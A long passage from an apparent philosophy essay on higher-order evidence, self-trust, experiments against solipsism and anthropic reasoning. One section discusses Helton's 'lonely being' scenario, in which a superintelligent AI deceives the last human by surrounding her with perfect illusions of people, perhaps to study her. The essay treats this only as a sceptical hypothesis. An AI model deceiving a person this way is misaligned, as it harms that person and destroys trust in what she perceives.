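Foley then extends this trust to other people. We get our opinions, and even our ways of thinking, largely from others, whose faculties and surroundings are much like ours. Anyone who trusts themselves would therefore be inconsistent to give other people's opinions no weight. But if a stranger's opinion contradicts mine, Foley holds that I lose my reason to give it weight, unless I have some special reason to think the stranger is better placed to know.

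Linda Zagzebski goes further in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). People trust their faculties before they think about it, and when they reflect, they find that they can't prove them reliable without using them. A conscientious person, who does her best to reach the truth, keeps trusting them because she has no other way to reach it. But the fact that these faculties are *hers* is no reason to think them reliable. She trusts them as human faculties, used with care, and she can see that other people have them too. To be consistent, she must therefore trust others as well. When she disagrees with one of them, she can't favor her own opinion by default and has to work out which of the two she trusts more on reflection. Some philosophers deny that reasons for trusting oneself extend to trusting everyone, but the argument requires only that they extend to some other people.

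An agent with nobody to consult loses one way of discovering its own mistakes. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) describes two friends, equally accurate in the past, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should become much less confident and treat the two answers as about equally likely. Someone who dined alone would have paid $43 without doubting it. Kelly (2010) has a similar example in which two people each consult a thermometer, and a person with only one thermometer would never see two readings disagree.

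A lone agent can still compare what it sees with what it hears, or its memory with a diary. But it has to interpret all of them with the same judgement, so a fault in that judgement can spoil every comparison. Another person's judgement is less likely to fail at the same time and in the same way.

Other people are an imperfect check on one's senses. The three men on South Georgia confirmed one another's mistake, and the patient in Geneva didn't believe her doctors. Company gives the traveller more sources to compare, but she still relies on her own senses to hear or read what other people say.

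Asking others has a further problem when the question is whether one is alone. Anyone on the platform who told the traveller that she was alone there would be wrong, though she could telephone somebody watching the station's cameras from another town. But nobody could correctly tell her that hers was the only mind, because anyone who answered would have a mind too.

### Possible errors and likely ones

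The traveller's eyes could always be wrong, but Pryor and Wright both think she may ignore this possibility, as she usually does, until she has a specific reason for suspicion. For Pryor, only ordinary evidence, of the kind that scientists and people in the street use, can defeat her trust in what she sees. His example is a message scrolling across the bottom of her field of vision that says she is a brain in a vat. A philosopher's reminder that she *could* be a brain in a vat is not evidence of this kind. Wright suggests that she needs independent support only for assumptions she has a specific reason to doubt.

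When the suspected fault is in the senses, ordinary probability is enough to deal with both. Miriam Schoenfield explains how in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (2025). Imagine that someone looks at a wall to find out whether it is red, and treat their colour vision as an instrument that gives the right answer with probability *r*, whether or not the wall is red. If their prior that the wall is red is *p*, and it looks red, their new credence should be

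*p* × *r* ÷ (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*))

If they then learn that their colour vision is no better than chance, *r* becomes 0.5, and the formula gives *p* again. Someone who began 0.8 confident that the wall was red goes back to 0.8, and someone who began at 0.4 goes back to 0.4. The news cancels the effect of looking, but it isn't evidence that the wall is some other colour.

An agent doesn't need a sharp line between the bare possibility that its senses are faulty and a specific reason to suspect they are. A bare possibility has a very small probability, and a specific reason makes that probability large enough to matter. Faults in the agent's reasoning are harder to treat this way.

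### The pilot and the bull

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes Aisha, who is flying a small plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She reads the dials, does the calculation correctly, and concludes that she has. Then she notices that she is high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude get the right answer only half the time.

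The dials and Aisha's eyes are working properly. She has received higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well she is thinking rather than about the fuel. Christensen holds that this evidence should make her less confident, even though her calculation was correct.

His own main example is a logic puzzle. A volunteer in an experiment is told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, then asked which of four statements about Ferdinand must be true. She sees at once that the only correct answer is that he is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that her coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, without noticing anything unusual, and has no effect on the other 20%. She is in fact one of the unaffected 20%.

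Christensen thinks she should still lose confidence. He asks whether she could reasonably bet heavily on her answer, or prescribe a critical dose of medicine based on similar reasoning without asking a colleague to check it. Arguing that she must be immune because her answer is obviously correct would not help, since she has seen videos of other volunteers who insisted on the same thing while giving absurd answers.

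The puzzle is that nothing she has learned weakens the logic. The facts about Ferdinand still guarantee her answer, and a friend who knows everything she knows, including that she took the drug, has no reason to doubt it. Christensen concludes that she has to "bracket" her reasoning, or set it aside to some extent, even though it is sound.

Christensen contrasts this with an ordinary faulty instrument. Suppose a scientist considers on Sunday what to believe if Monday's reading supports her theory but a power surge has upset the equipment. She can already see that the reading would be worthless, and learning of the surge on Monday wouldn't require her to change her mind. Now suppose the equipment will work, but somebody will put a reason-distorting drug in her breakfast coffee. On Sunday, she can see that the reading would still support her theory. But if she learns on Monday that she has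 taken the drug, Christensen thinks she shouldn't trust her own judgement that it does.

### Those who would stand firm

Christensen's opponents fall into two camps. Steadfasters say that Aisha should go on believing both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence shows it. Schwarz names Tal (2021) as an example. Michael Titelbaum defends a nearby position with the slogan "mistakes about rationality are mistakes of rationality", meaning that a rational person can't be wrong about what rationality requires in her situation. But a steadfast Aisha looks reckless, especially if she has passengers.

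Level-splitters, such as Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, say that Aisha should stay confident about the fuel but doubt whether her evidence supports that confidence. This view applies each piece of evidence to the question it bears on, but Sophie Horowitz objects that if Aisha reasoned this way on many flights, she could count each of her conclusions as correct and infer that hypoxia had never affected her.

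Lasonen-Aarnio objects that Christensen's side can't say where doubt should stop. If evidence of bad reasoning can defeat any rule for forming beliefs, it can also defeat the rule that tells Aisha to respond to such evidence. If some rule is immune, it is unclear why it shouldn't be the ordinary rule "believe what your evidence entails". Thomas Kelly objects that if higher-order evidence requires people to ignore their original evidence, someone who botched the calculation and then heard about hypoxia would end up as rational as someone who did it perfectly. Christensen replies that the second person is still more rational overall, because she did every step properly.

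The disagreement may be partly about which question to ask. Schoenfield distinguishes the procedure it would be best to *follow* from the one it would be best to *plan* to follow. If Aisha could be sure of following it, the best procedure would be to believe whatever the dials really support. But if she plans to do that and becomes hypoxic, she will believe whatever she thinks the dials support, and half the time she will be wrong. A plan to lose confidence at high altitude works even if her reasoning fails. This strongly favours Christensen's advice for an agent that must decide in advance how to handle suspicion, but it doesn't show that the dials support the conclusion any less.

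### Is there a line between good doubts and bad ones?

Christensen's view seems to bring back the problem of the demon. If Aisha has to set aside her calculation because it may be faulty, why doesn't everyone have to set aside their senses for the same reason?

In *Deferring to Doubt*, Schoenfield describes doubting a belief as setting aside some of the things one normally relies on and asking whether one can still reach the belief without them. A man on his way to work worries that he left the stove on. He remembers that he cleaned it just before leaving and would have noticed if it were on, so he regains his belief that it is off. A detective who has worked all night concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. Her partner reminds her that her late-night reasoning has been no better than chance. If the detective sets aside that night's reasoning, she can't regain her belief, and many people think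 she should return to even odds between her two suspects. But someone who sets aside all reasoning from past to future can't regain the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, and most people go on believing it anyway.

Christensen and Katia Vavova have tried to draw a line between the last two cases. After the detective sets aside the reasoning in question, her record still gives her a good reason to think she is *wrong*. The person who has set aside all reasoning from the past has no reason to think they are wrong, and only lacks a reason to think they are right. On this proposal, people should give up a belief in the first situation but not in the second.

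Schoenfield replies that this distinction is no use to someone who is trying to decide what to believe. The detective is either still relying on her reading of the evidence or not. If she is, she must conclude that Lucy did it and that her tired reasoning got lucky this time, so giving up her belief would be like deferring to somebody who knew less than she did. If she isn't, she has no reason left to think Lucy is more likely guilty than not, and even odds look right. Either way, it doesn't matter to her *why* the reasoning came into doubt. The same is true of the person who wonders about the sunrise. Schoenfield considers whether the detective could decide from a third, neutral standpoint, but any set of commitments either includes the reasoning or leaves it out.

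She concludes that people can't use truth-seeking deliberation to settle which doubts to act on. She speculates that we are like a robot on Mars whose designer made it distrust its calculations when its battery is low, but not everything it learned on Earth. The robot couldn't justify this difference, which only reflects where its designer thought it was likely to fail. Natural selection may have left us sensitive to errors our ancestors often made, such as misreading a situation when tired. But we can't use this explanation to justify acting on some doubts and not others, because we believe it only if we already trust what we have learned about the past.

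Schoenfield argues only that Christensen and Vavova's view can't guide a deliberator, and she allows that it may still be a truth about rationality. She also admits that one crucial claim in her argument, that ordinary updating wouldn't bring the detective back to even odds, isn't obvious. Her 2025 paper sketches how something like ordinary updating could do this. A person might start with no quick opinion about what some evidence supports, think it through, and treat the result as a reading from an instrument. If she then learned that the instrument was no better than chance, she would return to where she started, just as the person looking at the wall did. Schoenfield offers this as a description of what people do, not as a theory of ideal rationality.

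The argument also leaves out doubts about the senses that come with a known chance of error, since ordinary updating already deals with those.

### The traveller and the coffee

The traveller is still on the platform and still sees nobody. She drank a cup of coffee from the café on the train, and now she reads in a message on her phone that the café put a drug in one cup in five, chosen at random. The drug makes other people invisible and inaudible to anyone who takes it. Assume that her senses are otherwise perfect and the message is true.

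She is certain to see nobody if the station is empty, and has a 0.2 probability of seeing nobody if it is occupied, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.2 = 5. The ratio for the silent beacons of Flight 447 was at most 5. How confident she should be that the station is empty also depends on when she arrived.

| Credence before looking that the station is empty | Credence now that it is empty | Credence now that she took the drug |
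|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (after the last train) | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 (late evening) | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 (rush hour) | 0.05 | 0.96 |

At rush hour, she should be almost certain that she is standing in a crowd, even with only a 20% chance of the drug. That chance therefore doesn't by itself make her 80% sure that the station is empty. If the 20% already took account of what she saw, as it might if a doctor had asked her about it before estimating the chance, then in the late-evening case she would be 90% confident that the station is empty (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9).

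In a blog post, *Evidentialism, conservatism, skepticism*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a similar drug, which has a 50% chance of causing realistic hallucinations of rain. If it seemed to be raining after he took the drug, Schwarz would be not much more than 50% confident that the experience was reliable. He observes that a known chance seems to override the usual norm of trusting one's senses. Even 50% is too high if the drug always causes the hallucination when it works. In a place where it rains three days in ten, the credence that the experience is genuine should then be about 23%.

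White's argument implies that the traveller should start from her credence that her eyes would deceive her, which gives the figures in the table. Christensen would presumably accept those figures, because a drug that affects only the traveller's senses is like the scientist's disturbed equipment and doesn't require her to set aside any reasoning.

On Pryor's view, the message is ordinary evidence that her senses may be malfunctioning. Before the message, she could rely on what she saw, but now she needs a reason to rule out the drug, and that reason can't depend on the station's looking empty. Dogmatism alone doesn't determine how small the chance of the drug would have to be before she could ignore it.

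She seems to meet Wright's first condition, because a 20% chance is hardly a sufficient reason to *believe* that she took the drug. But she fails his second, because she could take a blood test that relied on much more secure assumptions. His suggestion about specific misgivings also applies, so any support she gets from looking can be no stronger than her grounds for thinking that she is free of the drug. Her overall credence that the station is empty can be higher than those grounds alone would justify, since it might be empty even if she did take the drug.

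On Williamson's view, the answer depends on whether her cup contained the drug. If it didn't, she knew the station was empty when she looked, and she had excellent evidence until the message arrived. Whether she still has it depends on whether a true warning about a drug she never took can destroy her knowledge. If her cup did contain the drug, she never had that evidence. The view explains why one traveller was better off than the other, but neither can tell which of the two she is, so neither can use it to decide how confident to be.

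Foley would have her ask whether her confidence could survive her own criticism. If she accepts the one-in-five chance and can do the sum, a late-evening credence much above 0.83 could not survive it. On Zagzebski's account, she should consult other people. She could text the station's control room, where the operator has human eyes like hers and hasn't drunk the coffee. Looking along the platforms again would help no more than looking again at a frozen monitor.

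She might hope to dismiss the message as a hallucination. But if the drug produced the message, then she has taken the drug.

The drug could instead leave her senses alone and make her reasoning no better than a coin toss. Without looking, she has worked out from the timetable and the ticket barrier records that everyone must have left, and her reasoning is correct. If she treats her reasoning as an instrument that is always right without the drug and right half the time with it, her late-evening credence that the station is empty should be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9.

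The views disagree here. Christensen would have the traveller lower her confidence that the station is empty to about 0.9. A steadfaster would have her stay as confident as the records warrant, since she read them correctly. A level-splitter would have her stay just as confident, while giving some credence to the possibility that the records don't support that conclusion. On the account in Schoenfield's *Deferring to Doubt*, the lower figure will look right to her if she sets her reasoning aside, and the higher one will if she doesn't. For an agent that has to choose a policy before it knows which cups contain the drug, 0.9 is the better choice, because exactly nine in ten of the travellers who conclude on such an evening that the station is empty will be right.

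## Can experience show an agent that its mind is not the only one?

When the traveller on the platform texted the control room, she assumed that someone with a mind would read the message. Wright doesn't think his kind of entitlement covers that assumption. Experience might support it instead, but an ordinary conversation won't, because a solipsist could have exactly the same conversation. She needs an experience that a mind would be unlikely to have if no other minds existed.

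In 1912 Bertrand Russell suggested that a hungry cat is evidence against solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists. If the cat is only patches in his field of vision, it doesn't exist while he is out of the room, so it is odd that it is hungrier when he comes back. Russell concluded that real objects explain experience more simply than solipsism does. In *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015) object that people dream of hungry cats that don't exist, and that a world of billions of people isn't obviously simpler than one stream of experience. But they like Russell's method of treating solipsism as a hypothesis and asking how well it explains the evidence, so they designed three experiments to test it.

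### A solipsist does some science

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel was the subject of the experiments, and his graduate student Alan Moore was the collaborator whose existence was in doubt. They tested an extreme version of solipsism, the view that nothing exists except Schwitzgebel's stream of conscious experience. On this view, there are no material objects, no other minds, and not even an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel.

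Schwitzgebel allowed himself to rely on introspection, ordinary scientific reasoning, and his memory of what had happened that day since the experiments began. He didn't assume that anything had existed the day before.

Schwitzgebel argued that if nothing existed besides his own stream of experience, he should never meet anything that calculated better than he did, retained details he had forgotten, or consistently beat him at chess. Showing that he didn't control his experience wasn't enough to refute solipsism. He tried to draw the queen of clubs by willing it and got the ten of diamonds, but a lone stream of experience could contain patterns that its owner neither controls nor predicts, like the colours that drift about when people close their eyes.

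In the first experiment, an apparent spreadsheet produced 20 numbers between 1000 and 4000, none of them divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime. He then had the spreadsheet label them, and afterward worked out the answers by hand. He repeated the test with Roman numerals.

In the second, Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled as many as he could, then tried to pick them out of a list of 40. They did the same with 20 sets of three letters, this time with a two-minute delay. Moore then showed him what he said were the original lists.

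In the third, they played 20 games of speed chess, with about five seconds for each move.

| Test | Schwitzgebel | His apparent rival | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes, ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 right | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 right | 0.008 |
| Primes, Roman numerals | 13 of 20 right | Spreadsheet: 19 of 20 right | 0.044 |
| Three-digit numbers | Recalled 7 of 20, recognised 14 | Moore's list: all 20 checked out | below 0.001 for recall |
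| Three-letter sets | Recalled 8 of 20, recognised 18 | Moore's list: all 20 checked out | below 0.001 for recall |
| Chess | 2 wins | Moore: 17 wins, with 1 stalemate | below 0.001 |

The p value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equally good. In the recognition tests, Schwitzgebel scored significantly lower than Moore's list for the numbers but not for the letters. In the prime tests, the spreadsheet was right all 40 times. Its two apparent mistakes were Schwitzgebel's own, one in long division and one in converting a Roman numeral.

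In the memory test, Schwitzgebel couldn't compare Moore's second list with the first because he had mostly forgotten the first. Moore had therefore built each list from a simple rule, which he revealed only at the end. The numbers came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012, and the letters were every other letter of the best-known lines of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Everything on the second lists followed these rules, and so did everything Schwitzgebel remembered from the first.

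Schwitzgebel and Moore estimate the chance of such a fit arising by accident at about one in a million, even if there were a billion simple rules to choose from. Their calculation counts an item as a match only if it is in the same place in the list. If order doesn't matter, the chance for the seven remembered numbers is closer to one in 2,500, which is still small. So the forgotten items probably followed the rules too, and something preserved them while they were absent from his mind.

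### Could a lone mind have had these experiences?

Schwitzgebel infers that something exists outside his stream of experience, because that best explains why he kept losing. A solipsist can reply that experiences follow one another in regular ways without anything outside them causing this. For example, when Schwitzgebel seems to move his eyes to the left, the scene seems to shift to the right, and a solipsist can treat this as a basic law of experience.

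The philosopher Hans Reichenbach imagined people who live inside a cube and see matching shadows on its ceiling and wall. When a bird's shadow on the ceiling flaps its wings, so does one on the wall. Reichenbach thought the inhabitants would eventually infer that something outside was casting both. *Hans Reichenbach's Cubical World* (2013) points out that the inference fails if they could reasonably believe that only the shadows exist, with laws connecting them.

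The experiments are harder to explain in this way than the shadows. A law of experience that made the word "prime" appear in the right places would have to depend on something that isn't visible in the numerals. 1867 and 3023 are both prime, but 1867 looks no more like 3023 than like 1387, which isn't prime. The law would also have to work for Roman numerals. To explain the memory test, the solipsist needs a law that connects sounds heard earlier with letters seen later, through a speech that Schwitzgebel didn't notice in either. Alternatively, Schwitzgebel could have invented the rules when Moore seemed to reveal them, but then the rules would have had to influence the earlier lists backwards in time.

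How much the spreadsheet's success counts against solipsism depends on how likely it is that, if Schwitzgebel is alone, his experience follows a law that produces the right answers. He was right on 24 numbers out of 40, and a spreadsheet no better than him would have had about a one in 750 million chance of getting all 40 right. But if the chance of such a law is 0.01, the likelihood ratio against solipsism can never exceed 100, however many numbers he tests, as with the frozen monitor. The memory and chess experiments are more useful than testing another thousand primes, because explaining their results under solipsism seems to require different laws.

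A determined solipsist could explain all three with the law that experience always unfolds exactly as if there were an outside world. Schwitzgebel and Moore reject this as unscientific because all its predictions are taken from the rival hypothesis. Their objection is fair, but no experiment could support it, since two hypotheses with identical predictions fit any evidence equally well. The objection must therefore be a reason to give the solipsist's hypothesis a low prior.

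### The unconscious chess master

Schwitzgebel and Moore argue that even if an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel knows the primes and is good at chess, solipsism as they defined it would still be false, because something would exist besides his conscious experience. He noticed no conscious wish to lose, and they give the same reply to the possibility that he unconsciously wanted to. They also doubt that he dreamed the games. Dreams of losing at chess tend to be vague about the moves, and if a dream did contain moves too clever for him to think of, some unconscious part of his mind must have found them.

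This reply succeeds only because of how the paper defines solipsism. The paper sets aside a wider solipsism that allows an unconscious part of one's own mind, and its results don't count against that version. Someone who wants to know whether she is alone would still be alone if the chess master were part of her own unconscious. Under his own rules, Schwitzgebel can't object that human brains are unable to unconsciously test 20 large numbers in an instant, because he learned what brains can do before the experiments began.

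The experiments also depend on memory and induction. If the world began two seconds ago, complete with false memories, the chess games never happened. Schwitzgebel and Moore set such doubts aside as a different kind of scepticism because, like Wright, they think every inquiry has to assume something. So the experiments can help only someone who trusts her own memory and reasoning and doubts only that anything exists besides her own mind.

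A character in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* fears that he has gone mad, so he asks a satellite for some figures about its orbit, puts the printout in a drawer without looking, and spends over an hour calculating the answers himself. In the passage quoted in *Proof that the external world exists* (2014), he reasons that if his own deranged mind had invented the satellite's figures, they couldn't match his calculations. But if he could imagine the satellite, he might also imagine that the figures matched.

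### Something superior, but is it somebody?

Whatever beat Schwitzgebel at chess need not have had a mind. Schwitzgebel and Moore acknowledge that a chess program could have beaten him as easily as Moore did. Similarly, a spreadsheet can find primes, and a sheet of paper can preserve a list. Schwitzgebel and Moore think this makes no difference, and they are right for their purpose, which is only to show that something else exists. But it matters for the claim that no other mind exists, because a lone mind surrounded by good machines would have got the same scores.

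In a later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel concedes that the experiments establish almost nothing about what the outside world is like, except that it can host intelligence and keep its properties for a few hours. It could be material, divine, a demon, or part of himself. He still tentatively concludes that Moore exists as an independent mind. That may well be reasonable, but the chess scores don't support it over the hypothesis that he was playing a machine.

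Moore jokes at the end that he agrees that he exists but isn't sure he should accept that Schwitzgebel does. In their small world, Moore seems to be a chess-playing god, and a god couldn't escape solipsism by this method.

As the joke suggests, the method works only for an agent that something else can outdo. Most people meet this condition easily. Karl Popper had already argued against solipsism on the grounds that he couldn't have written Shakespeare's plays, and Moore could have tried the prime test himself. But an agent that never forgot anything and was never outdone would have no defeats from which to infer another mind.

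### The last human

Schwitzgebel began by doubting everything outside his experience, but most philosophers who write about other minds take the physical world for granted. *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others’ Minds* (2025), for example, assumes that we can know about tables, chairs and pebbles, and asks only how we know about other people. An agent could be right about the whole physical world and still have the only mind in it.

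Helton (2021), in *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism*, describes a "lonely being" scenario. A woman with an ordinary body, living on an ordinary planet, is the last human. Superintelligent AI has surrounded her with perfect illusions of people, which she can see, hear, touch and smell, perhaps to study how a human behaves in company. She seems to have friends, neighbours and colleagues, and to share the planet with about seven billion other people. Helton calls the illusions "faux-folk". They have no thoughts, feelings or wishes, conscious or otherwise.

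In one version, the AI that made the illusions still exists, so there is another mind, though she has never met it. In the other version, the makers have died out and the illusions continue without them, so hers is the only mind.

Helton uses the scenario to argue that nobody knows that other minds exist. The argument depends on a closure principle, which holds that if you know one thing, and you know or could work out that it entails another, then you know the other thing too. The steps are:

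1. If other minds exist, you are not the only mind in a world of illusions. Anyone can work this out.
2. By closure, if you knew that other minds exist, you would know that you are not in the lonely being scenario.
3. So if you don't know that you are not in the scenario, you don't know that other minds exist. This is Helton's first premise.
4. You don't know that you are not in the scenario. This is the second premise.
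5. Therefore you don't know that other minds exist.

The first step holds only if the makers are extinct. If they still exist, the argument supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that you don't know whether the people you meet have minds.

Helton wants to show only that the conclusion is hard to refute, and doesn't endorse it. One way to resist it is to deny closure, as Dretske did with his disguised mules. But closure seems obviously right in everyday cases. For example, someone who knows that she parked on Morris Street can conclude that she didn't park on Witherspoon Street. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists such as Dretske and Robert Nozick hold that people can have knowledge even if nobody can answer the radical sceptic. Others deny the second premise, and say either that the lonely woman could find out that she was alone or that the rest of us can know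 we aren't in her position.

### Does acting like a person take a mind?

Behaviourists hold that anything disposed to behave in every way like a creature with a mind has a mind. If they are right, the scenario is impossible, because the illusions would have minds. Helton replies with an imaginary program devised by the philosopher Ned Block. The program stores a sensible answer to every possible question, given everything said so far in the conversation, and replies by looking the answer up. It could converse as well as any person, but a program that only looks up answers doesn't seem to understand anything, so behaving like a creature with a mind doesn't seem to guarantee having one.

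Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, comes from injury, causes worry and the wish for it to stop, and leads to wincing. On this view the illusions could wince at the right moments and still lack pain, because nothing inside them would play the role of the worry or the wish. Block's program is also a counterexample to a further claim a functionalist could make, that the right outward behaviour always brings the right inner states. So functionalism describes what the woman's neighbours would need in order to have minds, but gives her no way to find out whether they have it.

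Many philosophers think that an exact physical copy of a thinking brain would also think, so an agent might study neuroscience and compare her neighbours' brains with her own to find out whether they have minds. But if her perceptions were an illusion, the brains she examined would be part of it, just as a thief who controlled a guard's monitor could show the guard whatever he tested for.

The agent might also hope to perceive directly that its neighbours have minds. Helton thinks people often perceive what others intend, but doubts that this could settle whether anyone else has a mind, because lifeless things regularly look alive to us.

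### The best explanation

The most natural reply is that people seem to have minds because they do, which explains their behaviour far better than secret illusions would. The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that we will find a better solution.

Helton answers by comparing the scenario with the simulation hypothesis, the idea that we live inside a computer simulation. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future AI could and would simulate whole human civilisations, it might simulate so many that we should expect to be in one. He assumed that the simulated people would have minds. But Helton suggests that an AI built to respect human rights might refuse to create billions of people who would suffer from disease and disaster. It might simulate just one mind, or a few, and fake the rest. AI with similar aims might also surround the last human with illusions in the physical world. Helton therefore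 considers the lonely being scenario roughly as probable as the simulation hypothesis, which some philosophers and physicists take seriously.

Schwitzgebel has a related worry, that a simulation might contain only you, in your room, reading a book. Most simulations we know of are small, and he sees no good reason to assume ours would be an exception.

Helton's comparison is a reason not to treat the scenario as impossible, but it doesn't make the scenario likely. It also depends on guesses about the motives of AI that doesn't exist yet. An AI that cared enough about people to avoid creating billions who would suffer might also object to deceiving one woman for her whole life. Helton suggests it might think like animal researchers and accept harming a few for the sake of the research, but not seven billion. That is possible, but so are many other motives, most of which wouldn't lead to a world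 of faux-folk.

The reply from best explanation therefore still seems to be a good reason for a high credence that other people have minds. It is less clear that it gives us *knowledge* that they do, since someone who is 99% confident that a lottery ticket will lose is usually reluctant to say that she knows it will. Helton's second premise could be true even if the scenario were very improbable, and an agent that works with credences can accept this and remain nearly sure that other minds exist.

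### Nobody is chasing the bus

Helton argues that doubting other minds would also take away much of the rest of our knowledge. Suppose the lonely woman meets her friend Marie at the grocery store, and Marie says that she enjoyed playing Frisbee and is worried about her niece. The woman comes to believe that Marie is pleased to see her, had fun and is worried. All three beliefs are false, because Marie has no feelings.

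Many beliefs about what people do would be false as well. A jogger with a squirrel running behind her isn't fleeing from it unless she means to get away. The other bodies in the lonely woman's world have no intentions, so none of them flees a war, protests or chases a bus, even if they move as people doing those things would. Her beliefs about countries and courts could also be false, if these exist only because people recognise them as such. Philosophers disagree about that, and Helton's argument doesn't depend on it.

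Helton concludes that for people like us, not knowing whether other minds exist is a form of scepticism about the external world. Critics might object that this name belongs to the view that we know nothing outside our own minds, and the lonely woman still knows about rocks and rain. Helton replies that philosophers already count someone whose brain was put in a vat five seconds ago as a victim of external-world scepticism, even though she still knows that the Normans invaded England in 1066. The lost beliefs should be important ones, Helton adds, since losing only trivial beliefs, such as how many commas were in a sentence, wouldn't deserve the name, but she admits that how many must be lost is vague. The conclusion also depends on the agent, since an extraterrestrial or an artificial intelligence with few beliefs about others would lose much less.

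If Helton is right, an argument that restores our knowledge of objects may still leave us without knowledge of people. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, tests this on a proposal by Chalmers, who argues that even a brain in a vat can ride a real train, because a train is whatever runs on tracks and carries passengers, and something in the computer feeding the brain its experiences does that. The same reasoning doesn't work for joy. If we discovered that a friend's behaviour came from a program like Block's, which is a look-up table, we would conclude that the friend had never felt joy, not that joy was a look-up table.

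### Losing at chess to an illusion

Schwitzgebel asks whether his experience rules out being alone. The lonely woman really is alone, but her experience is the same as it would be if she had seven billion neighbours. Suppose she repeats his three experiments with an illusion of Moore. The spreadsheet finds the primes, the illusion's lists turn out to be correct, and she loses 17 games of chess. She correctly concludes that something exists besides her own experience, but she would be wrong to conclude that she is not alone.

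The table shows how the experiments would change the beliefs of someone who started with some credence in each possibility. The numbers are invented and again include a 0.01 chance that a lone stream of experience would happen to follow the necessary laws.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of the results | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only my stream of experience exists | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
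| I am the only mind, among mindless illusions | 0.10 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Other people have minds | 0.80 | 1 | 0.89 |

The credence that no other mind exists falls from 0.20 to about 0.11, nearly all of it in the lonely being scenario. More chess won't reduce it further, because both remaining hypotheses predict the same defeats.

Helton defines the illusions as perfect, so the woman can't learn anything by watching for mistakes, as she might with a real set of illusions.

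## Does the bare fact of existing count against being alone?

The lonely woman can't find out by looking harder whether she has seven billion neighbours or none. Some philosophers think she has another piece of evidence that doesn't depend on her perceptions, namely that she exists. If a world with many people is more likely to contain her than a world with one person, her existence might count against her being alone.

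This argument involves self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is in the world. A tourist with a perfect map of a city lacks such a belief if she doesn't know which street she is on. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for using self-locating beliefs as evidence. Bostrom (2002) defends the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*. Under SSA, you reason as if you were a random draw from all the actual observers in a chosen group, called the reference class. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you reason as if you were a random draw from all *possible* observers, which favours worlds that contain more observers in your situation.

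### One person or a million

Suppose that a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it makes one person. On tails, it makes a million people and puts each in a separate room. Nobody else exists, and everyone the machine makes knows how it works. (Philosophers usually let God toss the coin, but then even the person on heads would have company.)

Each person then looks at a screen that shows whether the machine made anyone else. If the coin fell heads, the only person made correctly sees that it didn't. If it fell tails, each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly perceiving that nobody else was made. You look at your screen and perceive that you are the only one. How confident should you be that the coin fell tails and your perception is wrong?

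| What you compare | Heads | Tails | Credence in tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA: the expected number of observers with your evidence | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |
| SSA: the proportion of observers with your evidence | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| "Someone perceives this": the chance of at least one such observer | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.49999 |

Under SIA, the odds before you look at the screen are a million to 1 in favour of tails, because there are a million people you might be on tails and only one on heads. What you then see is 100,000 times as probable on heads, which brings the odds down to 10 to 1, still in favour of tails. SIA therefore implies that you should distrust your senses, even though they fail only once in 100,000 times.

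Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), if the reference class includes everyone, you would have existed whichever way the coin landed. Your existence is therefore no evidence about how it landed, and the odds start even. What you see then shifts them to 100,000 to 1 in favour of heads, so you should trust your senses almost completely.

The third answer comes from describing your evidence as "someone perceives that nobody else was made". Somebody certainly perceives this on heads, and almost certainly does on tails, because the chance that all million people see correctly is only about 0.00005. The evidence is nearly as probable either way, so your credence stays close to one half.

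SIA and SSA give the perception the same weight as evidence and differ only in the odds they assign before it. Suppose tails creates *N* people, each of whom has a probability *e* of failing to perceive the others. After you perceive that you are alone, SIA gives odds of *N* × *e* to 1 in favour of tails, so you should believe that you are alone only if *e* is smaller than 1/*N*. If tails creates a billion people, your senses would have to miss the others less than once in a billion times.

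SSA also depends on the reference class. If the class contains only people who perceive that they are alone, everyone in it has your evidence whether the coin lands heads or tails, and the answer returns to about a half. If it also contains a trillion people who live elsewhere however the coin lands, SSA gives about 0.91, like SIA, though then nobody the machine makes is the only mind. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, shows why SIA doesn't depend on the reference class. SIA in effect multiplies the prior by the size of the class and then, like SSA, by the proportion of the class with your evidence. The size cancels, leaving the prior multiplied by the number of observers with your evidence.

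The bare fact of existing matters only for the two larger claims, that no other mind exists and that no other beings like us exist in the universe. It doesn't help a guard decide whether a burglar is in the lobby, because the burglar exists whether or not he is there, and the guard knows he isn't the burglar.

### Would running the machine again settle it?

Running the machine 1,000 times might seem to test these answers. About 500 runs would come up heads, each making one person who correctly perceives that they are the only one made in that run. The other 500 would make 500 million people in total, about 5,000 of whom would wrongly perceive the same thing. So about 5,000 of the 5,500 people with that perception would be wrong, a proportion of 0.91.

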